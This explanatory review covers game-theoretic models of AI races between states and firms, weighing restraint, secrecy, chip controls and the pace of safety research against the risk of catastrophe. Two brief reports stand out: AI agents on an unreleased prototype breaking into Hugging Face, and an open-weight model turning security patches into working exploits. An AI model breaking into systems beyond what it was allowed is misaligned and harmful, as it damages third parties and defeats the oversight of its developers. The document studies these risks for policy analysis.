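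A model only a few months behind can still be much less capable. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when it came out in July. Yet it scored 32.2 per cent in a joint British and American test of hacking ability, while the top US models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

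All these figures compare released models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. But if the true lead is closer to three months than six, a leader that pauses has less time before the follower catches up than we estimated with the calibrated model. For a three-month lead, with the same mix of diffusion and the follower's own research, the simple formula gives six months instead of 12.

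### Do chip export controls widen the gap?

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Such controls are partly meant to lengthen a country's lead. Stanford's AI Index, as reported in The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent in 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. American private investment in AI was 23 times as large as China's. The narrower gap does not prove that the controls failed, because nobody can observe how large it would have been without them.

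The effect might be modest because, in the catch-up model, chip controls act mainly on the follower's own research, which supplies only a fifth of its progress at first. That research still matters because it determines how quickly the follower covers the last stretch, when diffusion has faded. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip restrictions, extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving diffusion, as better protection of the leader's algorithms might do, extends it to 14.9. If the leader uses the extra time to pause for longer, the global chance of catastrophe falls by about 5 percentage points with the chip restrictions and 11 with the reduced diffusion, again assuming that the first to finish ends the danger.

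The model does not show that guarding secrets is the better policy. The two changes are not equivalent, and the paper leaves out the cost and feasibility of each. In the simple formula, with a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, cutting either the follower's own research or diffusion by 10 per cent adds about 0.6 months.

### When acting alone works

A long lead helps most when the leader uses it early and when finishing first ends the danger from others. It helps less if AI develops slowly. When *Agreements Have a Clock* doubles the length of the full-speed period to 36 months, the leader's best pause still lasts about 12 months, but the global chance of catastrophe with that pause is 49 per cent instead of 29 per cent.

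A state that controls a chokepoint can restrain others without their consent. Lancieri and colleagues point out that one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes most of the chips used to train large models, and that few firms have the expertise to build or run such factories. But a chokepoint protects a state only if the state controls it or can persuade whoever does, and if the goods are hard to smuggle. AI chips are small and very valuable, so they may be easy to smuggle by the test that Lancieri and colleagues apply to other goods.

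Defences at home are more dependable against ordinary cyberattacks. AISI points out that because open-weight models lag behind closed ones, governments get advance notice of what attackers will soon be able to do without safeguards. A government that sees a closed model break into well-protected networks has perhaps half a year to prepare for open-weight models that can do the same. It may have to get software repaired faster as well as better. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Getting published fixes to users sooner requires no treaty, though it would not protect against an engineered pandemic.

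A state can also reduce the risk from abroad by sharing safety methods, if others will use them. In the catch-up model, the chance of catastrophe is 94 per cent when the leader pauses for 12 months and both programmes run to completion. It falls to 62 per cent if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader normally does, and to 47 per cent if the follower keeps its slower research but adopts half of the leader's safety progress, including what the leader learns during the pause.

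Even without any of these advantages, a state may do best to pause alone if racing is dangerous enough. In the paper's scenario, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The state leading at the start of an agreed pause would then rather keep waiting than restart, even if it caught its rival secretly advancing, but it would still be exposed to whatever the rival built.

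## Is competition between states over AI a prisoner's dilemma?

A state that fears its own AI enough may pause even while a rival races, but many people doubt that any government will see its situation this way. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that a state could break it too easily and would be tempted to, because superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) would bring a decisive advantage. Hunter Ash, another defender of racing, argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is a poor comparison. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them, he argued, but for those who fear AGI, building AGI already amounts to using it, and a state that had held back would have no means of retaliating.

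*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong, quotes both men and disputes their underlying assumption that each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does.

The fact that companies and governments are racing does not prove that racing benefits them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They really are competing at chess, but doing so is a mistake. Grace also imagines rival cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. Identifying the game that states are in requires comparing what each choice would bring them.

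### What a state gains by being first

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, make this comparison with very few assumptions. In their report for RAND, an American research organisation, two countries each choose once between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety, without seeing the other's choice. Exactly one will build AGI first, and being first is worth V more than being second. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which represents misuse, war and loss of control.

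A country that accelerates beside a slower rival raises its own chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The two are in a prisoner's dilemma when the value of this improvement exceeds the cost:

(0.5 − x)V > c.

If c is larger, the countries are in an assurance game. Suppose that being first is worth 12, being second is worth 2, and x is 0.2. If both countries keep to the baseline, each expects 7. A country that accelerates alone gains 0.3 × 10 = 3, minus c. If c is 2, it expects 8, so it is better off breaking away. If c is 5, it expects only 5, so it has no reason to break away.

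Despite the report's title, the prisoner's dilemma is only one of its two main results. But no level of danger in this model makes a country slow down once its rival has accelerated. Both countries will suffer c anyway, so accelerating still gains 3, and mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium even if c is 1,000. A similar effect appears in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where ruin harms both players equally and that harm cancels out when each compares its options.

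The cost cancels out of a country's decision only if the country's own choice does not affect the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one, which would change the game. If the second country's acceleration raised the cost from 5 to 9 in the example, that country would lose 4 and gain 3 by accelerating, so it would hold back even if its rival accelerated.

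Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose a pace that lasts over many rounds. In each round there is some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game, and until then each country earns ordinary returns from its AI. When c is 2, both countries would accelerate if the game had only one round. Over many rounds, with a 10 per cent chance of AGI arriving in each, both can keep to the baseline as long as this earns each of them at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference has to be at least 1, so restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer. The condition may be hard to meet even when AGI is far off, since a faster developer might well attract more customers. If the countries can punish each other and AGI is far enough away, mutual restraint only has to earn more than mutual acceleration.

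Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper. In its basic game, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation can become possible once the model includes accumulating dangers, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems.

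### How dangerous does racing have to be?

Ash claimed that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The LessWrong essay calculates the figure. It sets the value of mutual restraint at zero and supposes that winning the race safely is as good as losing it is bad. A state that races while its rival holds back will win, but it may lose control of its AI. Racing alone is worse than mutual restraint when the chance of losing control is above

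value of winning / (value of winning + harm from catastrophe).

The threshold is 50 per cent only if the catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10 per cent if the catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the states are in an assurance game. The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race, because that matters only when the rival races.

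The essay assumes that the first superintelligence decides the whole competition, so that only the winner's ability to control it matters. It also has to assign a value to winning, which is open to dispute. A reader of the essay commented that leaders might value victory very highly for personal reasons, such as expecting superintelligence to save them from ageing and death. Ash's point about retaliation also still partly holds, because a state that holds back and turns out to be wrong about its rival may have no second chance. It will therefore want strong evidence before it relies on the better equilibrium.

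Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument the premises of those who want to race. These are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage even over nuclear powers, and that governments know this, act rationally and care above all about survival. They argue that a race is extremely dangerous if these premises hold. A rival that expected such a weapon would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the weapon was finished. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also escape control and destroy the state that built it, and a race leaves less time to prevent that. Even an obedient system would give a few people enough power to overthrow their own country's democracy.

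The last danger may not deter leaders who expect to be those few people. But the main argument requires only that states want to survive. If nobody builds superintelligence as long as both sides hold back, a state that wants only to survive gains nothing by racing, so any risk from racing is a reason not to start. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game.

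Their example shows how much trust holding back could require. In it, the United States thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction. Racing gives it a 90 per cent chance of avoiding both, and holding back gives it 80 per cent, so it races. It should hold back only if it is at least 90 per cent sure that China will too.

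Katzke and Futerman reply that war and the other dangers make a race much worse than this, so states need less trust to cooperate. If racing left the United States with only a 50 per cent chance of survival, it would need to be only 50 per cent sure that China would cooperate. As printed, their payoff table rewards the state that cooperates alone, which contradicts the text and looks like a misprint. With that corrected, the table implies an even lower threshold of one in nine. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes a model of rival firms in which trust plays a similar part. With little trust the firms always race to disaster, while with a moderate amount they may either race or stop at once.

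The disagreement over whether AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma is therefore partly about what states want. If they want only security, they can have it by not racing as long as no other state races. If they also want wealth or supremacy, they may accept some danger to get it, and whether the competition is a prisoner's dilemma then depends on how large the danger and the potential gain are.

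### Would the winner dominate?

Winning a race to AGI may bring less power than supporters of racing expect. According to *Against racing to AGI*, they assume that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it can dominate everyone else, that a nation's safety depends on who controls it, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. The paper mainly questions whether controlling AGI would bring dominance. Very advanced AI might defeat a rival that had only today's systems, but not one a few months behind. Military strength also depends on making large numbers of drones and other weapons, and progress in robotics has been slow. A rival falling behind could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that runs it. AI might speed up its own development enough to create a huge lead, but that would also raise the chance that no human controlled the result.

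In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence. He argues that destroying all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons at once would be too complex to rely on, partly because nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys or find other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, the loser of an AI race would be poorer and weaker than the winner but still safe from invasion. That would remove the first premise of Katzke and Futerman's argument, which the case for racing also depends on. States would still compete for money and influence, but they would have less reason to take extreme risks.

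*Against racing to AGI* assigns numbers to these arguments, although it warns that only the order of the numbers matters. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. The danger of a race lowers the value of mutual racing to 1, and doubts about domination lower the value of racing alone to 3. A state now gets 3 from either choice if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if the rival races, so racing is never the worse choice. Only the last step, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, produces an assurance game. This increase represents the benefits of working together on safety and a lower risk of war, but governments would first have to agree on how to obtain them.

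The paper takes no position on whether a state should race if it is certain its rival will. It argues that nobody can be certain, because in 2025 governments were putting little money into frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries and many strong models had open weights. A state that started racing might provoke a rival that would not otherwise have raced. There was also evidence that states would race. The US government's AI plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title, and later that year the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

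### One model, several games

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* combines the prize, the danger and the lead in one model of two states that choose between racing and pausing. A state gets 1 if it builds superintelligence first and safely, and 1 − W if its rival does. W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0, where the loser is as well off as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −C. (C is now the cost of a catastrophe and not the payoff from mutual cooperation, as it was in the first table of games.)

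Two more quantities decide who wins. The leader is ahead by Δ, and σ measures how uncertain the race is. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Two level states (Δ = 0) each have an even chance of winning. The safety level s is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. But racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5, and racing raises a level state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent.

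Let L be a state's own chance of losing when both make the same choice. It does at least as well by pausing beside a pausing rival if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)](1 − e^(−B))L − 1,

and beside a racing rival if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)](e^B − 1)L − 1.

For level states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the first threshold is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. The second is 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.9. The next table shows what a state can expect on either side of each threshold.

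| Cost of catastrophe, C | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.06 | Assurance |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Assurance |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Harmony |

When C is below 1.6, both states race. When it is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these values, each pauses if it thinks the other is likely enough to do the same. The minimum likelihood required falls from 79 per cent at C = 2 to 20 per cent at C = 5. Making a catastrophe look worse can therefore encourage states to pause even when it does not change the type of game.

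In this model, unlike in the RAND model, a state can benefit from pausing alone because the outcome depends on the winner's precautions. If one of two evenly matched states pauses while its rival races, it still has an 18 per cent chance of winning safely, which lowers the overall chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent. This reduction is small, so it makes up for the lost chance of victory only if C is large.

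The thresholds also depend on the prize, the uncertainty and the lead:

| Situation | Pauses beside a pausing rival if C is at least | Pauses beside a racing rival if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Level states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Level states, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Level states, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader with Δ = 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Follower with Δ = 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

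A smaller advantage for the winner favours restraint, which supports the doubts about domination. Greater uncertainty also favours restraint, because cutting corners on safety then has less effect on who wins.

When one state has a clear lead and C is 2, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, because it is likely to win anyway and does not want to risk a catastrophe. The follower races whatever the leader does, because racing is its best hope of winning. The paper calls this situation "subversion". More trust would not help, because the follower is not racing out of fear that the leader will race. If C is 5, the leader still pauses whatever the follower does, but the follower now does best to pause too. Evenly matched states with the same C would have to trust each other to reach that result. A clear lead can therefore prevent or secure a joint pause, depending on how much the follower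 fears a catastrophe.

### How much rests on the assumptions

The model makes a pause unusually attractive because, if both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk. A real moratorium might end with the technology still dangerous, or last so long that nobody receives the benefits. Because one state always builds superintelligence in the model, the two states' chances of winning add up to one, and σ can only measure how far a lead or extra speed decides the race. It does not quite capture doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, which is what the paper uses it to represent.

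The paper bases its 15 per cent risk on surveys of AI researchers. It reports that median estimates of the chance of human extinction were about 5 per cent, and that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on that scale. An earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. The 15 per cent figure is a judgement between these numbers and does not measure how much danger racing adds.

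The parameter s sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. Raising the risk of racing from 15 to 30 per cent lowers the first threshold for level states from 1.6 to about 0.6. But it raises the second from 8.9 to about 21, because a state that takes more risks also moves faster and is harder to beat. If the speed advantage stayed at its original value, the second threshold would instead fall to about 3. Whether a more dangerous race makes a state readier to pause alone therefore depends on how much speed states gain by taking more risk, which nobody has measured.

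Each state chooses only once in the model, so it cannot respond to a breach or wait until safety research has paid off. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* suggests that in a longer game a state might pause until a head start became worth more than further safety work. The model also ends when one state succeeds, although the loser might go on to build a dangerous system. The paper predicts that additional players would make restraint harder, and that a third option, such as developing more carefully without stopping, would be the best choice only in very specific circumstances.

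Finally, the model treats each state as a single decision-maker. An American president who faces an election within four years might race for reasons that have little to do with the country's long-term interest.

### The danger that leaders believe in

Every threshold above uses the same C for both states, but a government can act only on its own estimate. Suppose two level states have W = 1 and σ = 0.1, and one estimates the harm from a catastrophe at 5 while the other estimates it at 1. The second state's estimate is below both thresholds, so it races whatever its rival does. The first would join a mutual pause, but its estimate is below the 8.9 it would need to pause alone, so it races too once it knows its rival's estimate. Both would still race if the true harm were 50. One government's underestimate can therefore keep both states racing, and overestimates could also lead to a pause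 that the facts did not justify.

Leaders' beliefs about the prize also matter. In the same collection as Fearon's chapter, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do. A government that wrongly believed its rival was about to gain the power to disarm it might attack first. Sarah Kreps adds that it is dangerous in itself for states to spend a long period unable to tell how advanced their rivals are, and suggests that faster, more open progress towards AGI might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed makes developers neglect safety. If Kreps is right, a pause that left each side guessing about the other's progress would carry a risk that these models omit.

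Fear of falling behind may matter as much as any estimate of the risk of catastrophe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a race in which a player's unsafe choices raised that player's own risk of a setback. Players responded to their opponent's moves, to how they had begun the race and to the fear of falling behind, and their appetite for risk alone did not explain their unsafe choices.

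*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that governments have come to see loss of control as more costly. It cites public warnings by leading researchers, a 2023 poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, and the safety institutes that several governments set up from 2023 onwards. This is weak evidence about the views of the people who would decide. The paper also cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In addition, the model measures C relative to the value of winning. More capable AI can make victory look more valuable as well as making a catastrophe look worse, so C might not rise.

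The polls it cites are also American, but a mutual pause would depend just as much on what Chinese leaders believe. The LessWrong essay notes that Xi Jinping has mentioned in a speech the risk of losing control of AI, but adds that outsiders find this hard to interpret. Abraham and colleagues conclude that fear of catastrophe will lead the two countries to cooperate only if each can check what the other is doing and knows that the other shares the fear.

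## How do leads, secrecy and the speed of safety research affect restraint?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) found that knowing how far a rival has got can make an AI race more dangerous. Much of the later formal work on AI races builds on this paper. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability set by chance between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e measures enmity, and when it is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

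Suppose that every team knows every capability, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the next team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. It then expects about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. The two are equal when

s = Δ/e,

so this is the most safety the leader can afford. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 it can be completely safe.

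More rivals make a close race more likely. Among n teams, the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1), so if μ is 2, the gap shrinks from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. The table shows the chance of disaster in per cent for μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0 | 60 |
| Only their own capability | 33 | 67 |
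| Everyone's capability | 42 | 67 |

A team that doesn't know its own capability or its rivals' has an even chance of winning against one rival. Its own carelessness would often hurt it, so it chooses full safety. Against four rivals, its precautions matter only a fifth of the time, because that is how often it would win. A team that knows it is weak takes risks with safety because it is unlikely to win otherwise. When every team's capability is public, strong teams also take risks if a rival is close behind.

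Both findings have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and μ is large, extra rivals can lower the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 to 1.3 per cent. When e and μ are both low, two teams can be safer knowing each other's capability than knowing only their own. With both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent if they know each other's capability and 78 per cent if they don't.

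Less enmity always lowers the risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that sharing the prize also lowers it. If the winner must give half the prize to causes that every team values as highly as its own profits, enmity (e) is effectively halved, and a leader with a given narrow lead can maintain twice as much safety.

### Close races and lopsided ones

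In reality the strongest competitor sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore add luck to the model and apply it to two states. The chance of winning follows the same curve as in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, with the race's decisiveness, m, in place of 1/σ. A state whose score is higher by k wins with probability

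1/(1 + e^(−mk)),

where e is the usual mathematical constant and not enmity. A lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 73 per cent if it is 5 and 98 per cent if it is 20. Here too, more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners pays off more.

When states reveal their capabilities, some pairs discover that they are far apart and feel less pressure to cut corners on safety, while others discover that they are close and cut more. On balance, openness is safer than each state knowing only its own capability if luck matters a lot, but more dangerous if luck matters little. In the paper's main example, with enmity at 0.9, the balance between the two changes near m = 6, where a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 per cent of the time. States that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, are never worse off than states that know only their own, although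 few governments could choose that kind of ignorance.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with four cases from the Cold War:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities hidden** | South Africa's nuclear programme: little reaction from rivals | Intercontinental missiles: a large American build-up |
| **Capabilities public** | Satellites: an American rush after Sputnik | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: most states stay out |

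In the missile case, Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the Americans had more than 1,000. Khrushchev was bluffing, so the case is as much about false information as about secrecy. The four cases don't test the theory because they were picked to fit its four categories, and many other factors kept countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

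The history of the atomic bomb fits the point about decisiveness better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published their results on fission. As the uncertainty shrank, American scientists began to conceal their work and the government spent heavily on it. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can itself raise the risk, because it makes a race look more decisive than it is.

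A wide gap is reassuring only if the weaker state is willing to stay behind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a follower avoids a risky technology until it catches up if the follower is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderate. When hostility is high, a wider gap raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the paper. The risk also rises if the loser's experiments can cause a disaster as well as the winner's, because each state is then tempted to free-ride on the other's precautions.

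### Keeping pace with safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, so each can slow down and see whether its rival does the same. Neither of the two race models allows states to do this. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any time, and the hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time) may grow with the distance above the threshold. A firm that pauses above the threshold therefore remains in danger until the threshold catches up.

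A firm can race in every situation or follow a pacing strategy. Under pacing, two firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance together at speed g. If they start slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, but if they start far above it, they keep racing because they would lose too much by waiting. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether and when to wait.

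A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Future profits lose value at a discount rate r. Starting level at the threshold, with today's profit set at 1, each firm gets

pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + h).

Here h is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is under the true, possibly rising, one. Profits grow faster in a race, but each firm may lose them all. Pacing together is at least as good when

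h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

A second limit decides whether racing is a stable choice. When both firms slow down, each gives up (1 − g)(α − β) of growth, because its rival's slowdown makes up for part of the loss. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α. Racing in every situation is therefore an equilibrium as long as h is no higher than (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1:

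| Effective hazard, h | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Strategies that are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing only |

In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing but neither can bring it about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, h = 0.9 and the leader is at the threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the rival will race regardless, the leader can slow to the speed of safety until the rival draws level, and then race. This is worth 0.3396 to the leader, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing at once, so it races. If the rival will join it in pacing once they are level, the leader does better by slowing down. At h = 1.2, the temporary slowdown is worth 0.322 and racing 0.313, so the leader slows down temporarily even if the rival will never slow down.

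This is close to an assurance game played over time, but the opportunity for restraint can pass. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two equally advanced firms above the threshold will wait for safety only if it is at most about 0.12 units of time away, long enough for a joint race to raise profits by 13 per cent. If capability is further ahead of safety than that, both prefer to keep racing.

### Faster safety research and hidden models

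Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because firms that keep pace with safety lose less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the lower limit falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the upper limit from 1 to 0.4. With a constant hazard of 0.3, firms that could only race before can now pace as well. With a constant hazard of 0.9, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Fast enough safety research ends the racing equilibrium if the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as capability passes safety, because both limits then approach zero as g approaches 1. If the hazard instead builds up gradually from zero, faster research also makes racing safer, because capability takes longer to pull ahead of safety. The benefit of slowing down then shrinks along with the loss from slowing down. With the same profits and discount rate, if the hazard rises by κ for every unit of capability above the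 threshold, racing remains an equilibrium for any κ up to 4, however close safety research comes to full speed. Two states in that position would still need some way to move together from racing to pacing.

Secrecy about unfinished systems makes pacing harder to sustain. In an extension of the model, each firm sees its rival's capability only after a system is deployed, with a fixed lag L. A firm that breaks away can therefore race unseen for a time L and gain a lead of (1 − g)L before the other responds. In the middle region, pacing holds only if the lag is short enough. In the example with a constant hazard, the longest tolerable lag is about 0.09 units of time when h is 0.6 and about 0.61 when h is 0.9. Below the region's lower limit, pacing fails however short the lag is, and at or above the upper limit, it holds however long the lag is.

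Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten the lag. Their extension may understate the harm from secrecy, because it treats a hidden system as harmless until its developer deploys it. Systems can cause harm before release, as when OpenAI agents running on an unreleased prototype broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### What carries over to states

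Fudenberg and Koh model firms that want profit, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. The comparison of values requires only that each side gains from its own progress and loses from the other's, and that a disaster would ruin both. Governments should also care about deaths and other losses that are not counted in a firm's profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that counting these losses would make pacing easier to sustain.

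A higher β means that each rival suffers more from the other's progress. This lowers the first limit, (1 − g)(α − β), but doesn't change the second, (1 − g)α. Bitter rivals therefore have more to gain from slowing down together, but the point at which a state would benefit from slowing down alone stays the same.

Other features of the model fit states less well. The firm that falls behind still earns something, and the leader never reaches a point where it can shut its rival out for good. Safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so the model leaves out both the need to fund safety research and the temptation to free-ride on it. Both firms also know exactly where the threshold is, whereas governments may disagree about how safe a system is. Finally, a government must be able to control its own companies before it can set the pace of AI development.

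### Why another model predicts a rush

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has no region in which pacing survives. It describes the moment when either of two states could deploy AGI. The system is worth V if it works, which it does with probability π. Deployment costs I, and failure costs both states D, whoever caused it. If the winner takes everything, the two states get

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

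follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows. A state therefore prefers leading whenever V is above I/π, however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. The paper calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If π = 0.8, I = 4 and D = 100, the region runs from 5 to 30. At V = 20, a state expects −8 if it deploys and −20 if it lets its rival deploy, so both rush, although both would get 0 if neither deployed. A worse disaster only widens the region, since doubling D raises the upper limit from 30 to 55 and leaves the lower one at 5.

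The calculation compares deploying an unsafe system with letting a rival deploy an equally unsafe one. It leaves out the option that would be best for both states, which is for both to wait. The paper justifies this omission by assuming that the race is already under way and that each state takes its rival's acceleration for granted. Two evenly matched firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are in the same position if one of them is certain to race. The frontier then moves at full speed whatever the other does, so racing can persist even when pacing is better for both. But in their model a firm can slow down and its rival can see this and respond, whereas deploying AGI ends the preemption game at once. The preemption model fits the last days of a winner-takes-all race, but it is weak evidence that states can't restrain themselves earlier.

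A state has more reason to rush if it believes its own system is safer than its rival's. If it thinks its system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70, deploying first seems to cut everyone's expected loss by 0.1 × 100 = 10. This "saviour premium" exceeds the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even if V were zero. Both states can believe that their own system is the safer one, and a higher estimate of D makes each more eager to deploy first.

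### What openness reveals

The disagreement over openness is partly about what a state learns and when. In the race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state makes only one choice, after learning its rival's capability, so it can use the knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, states could use the same knowledge to confirm that a rival is still keeping pace and to respond if it isn't. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can hamper the trust an agreement needs. Evidence that two rivals are level is therefore most dangerous when they have no agreement to restrain them. In the preemption paper, the effect of openness also depends on timing. Early on, a leader that can see its rival is years away has time to be careful, but a follower that sees the leader about to finish may deploy whatever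 it has.

Knowing what a rival intends to do helps more reliably, though it can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two firms that can stop permanently but learn of each other's stop only after a random delay. If news travels too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If it travels fast enough, both eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first. Firms may also suspect that a rival will never stop. When this suspicion is strong, both keep racing until disaster. When trust is moderate, they may either stop at once or race forever, and faster news can at first make things worse because a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop. Even faster news restores the early stop.

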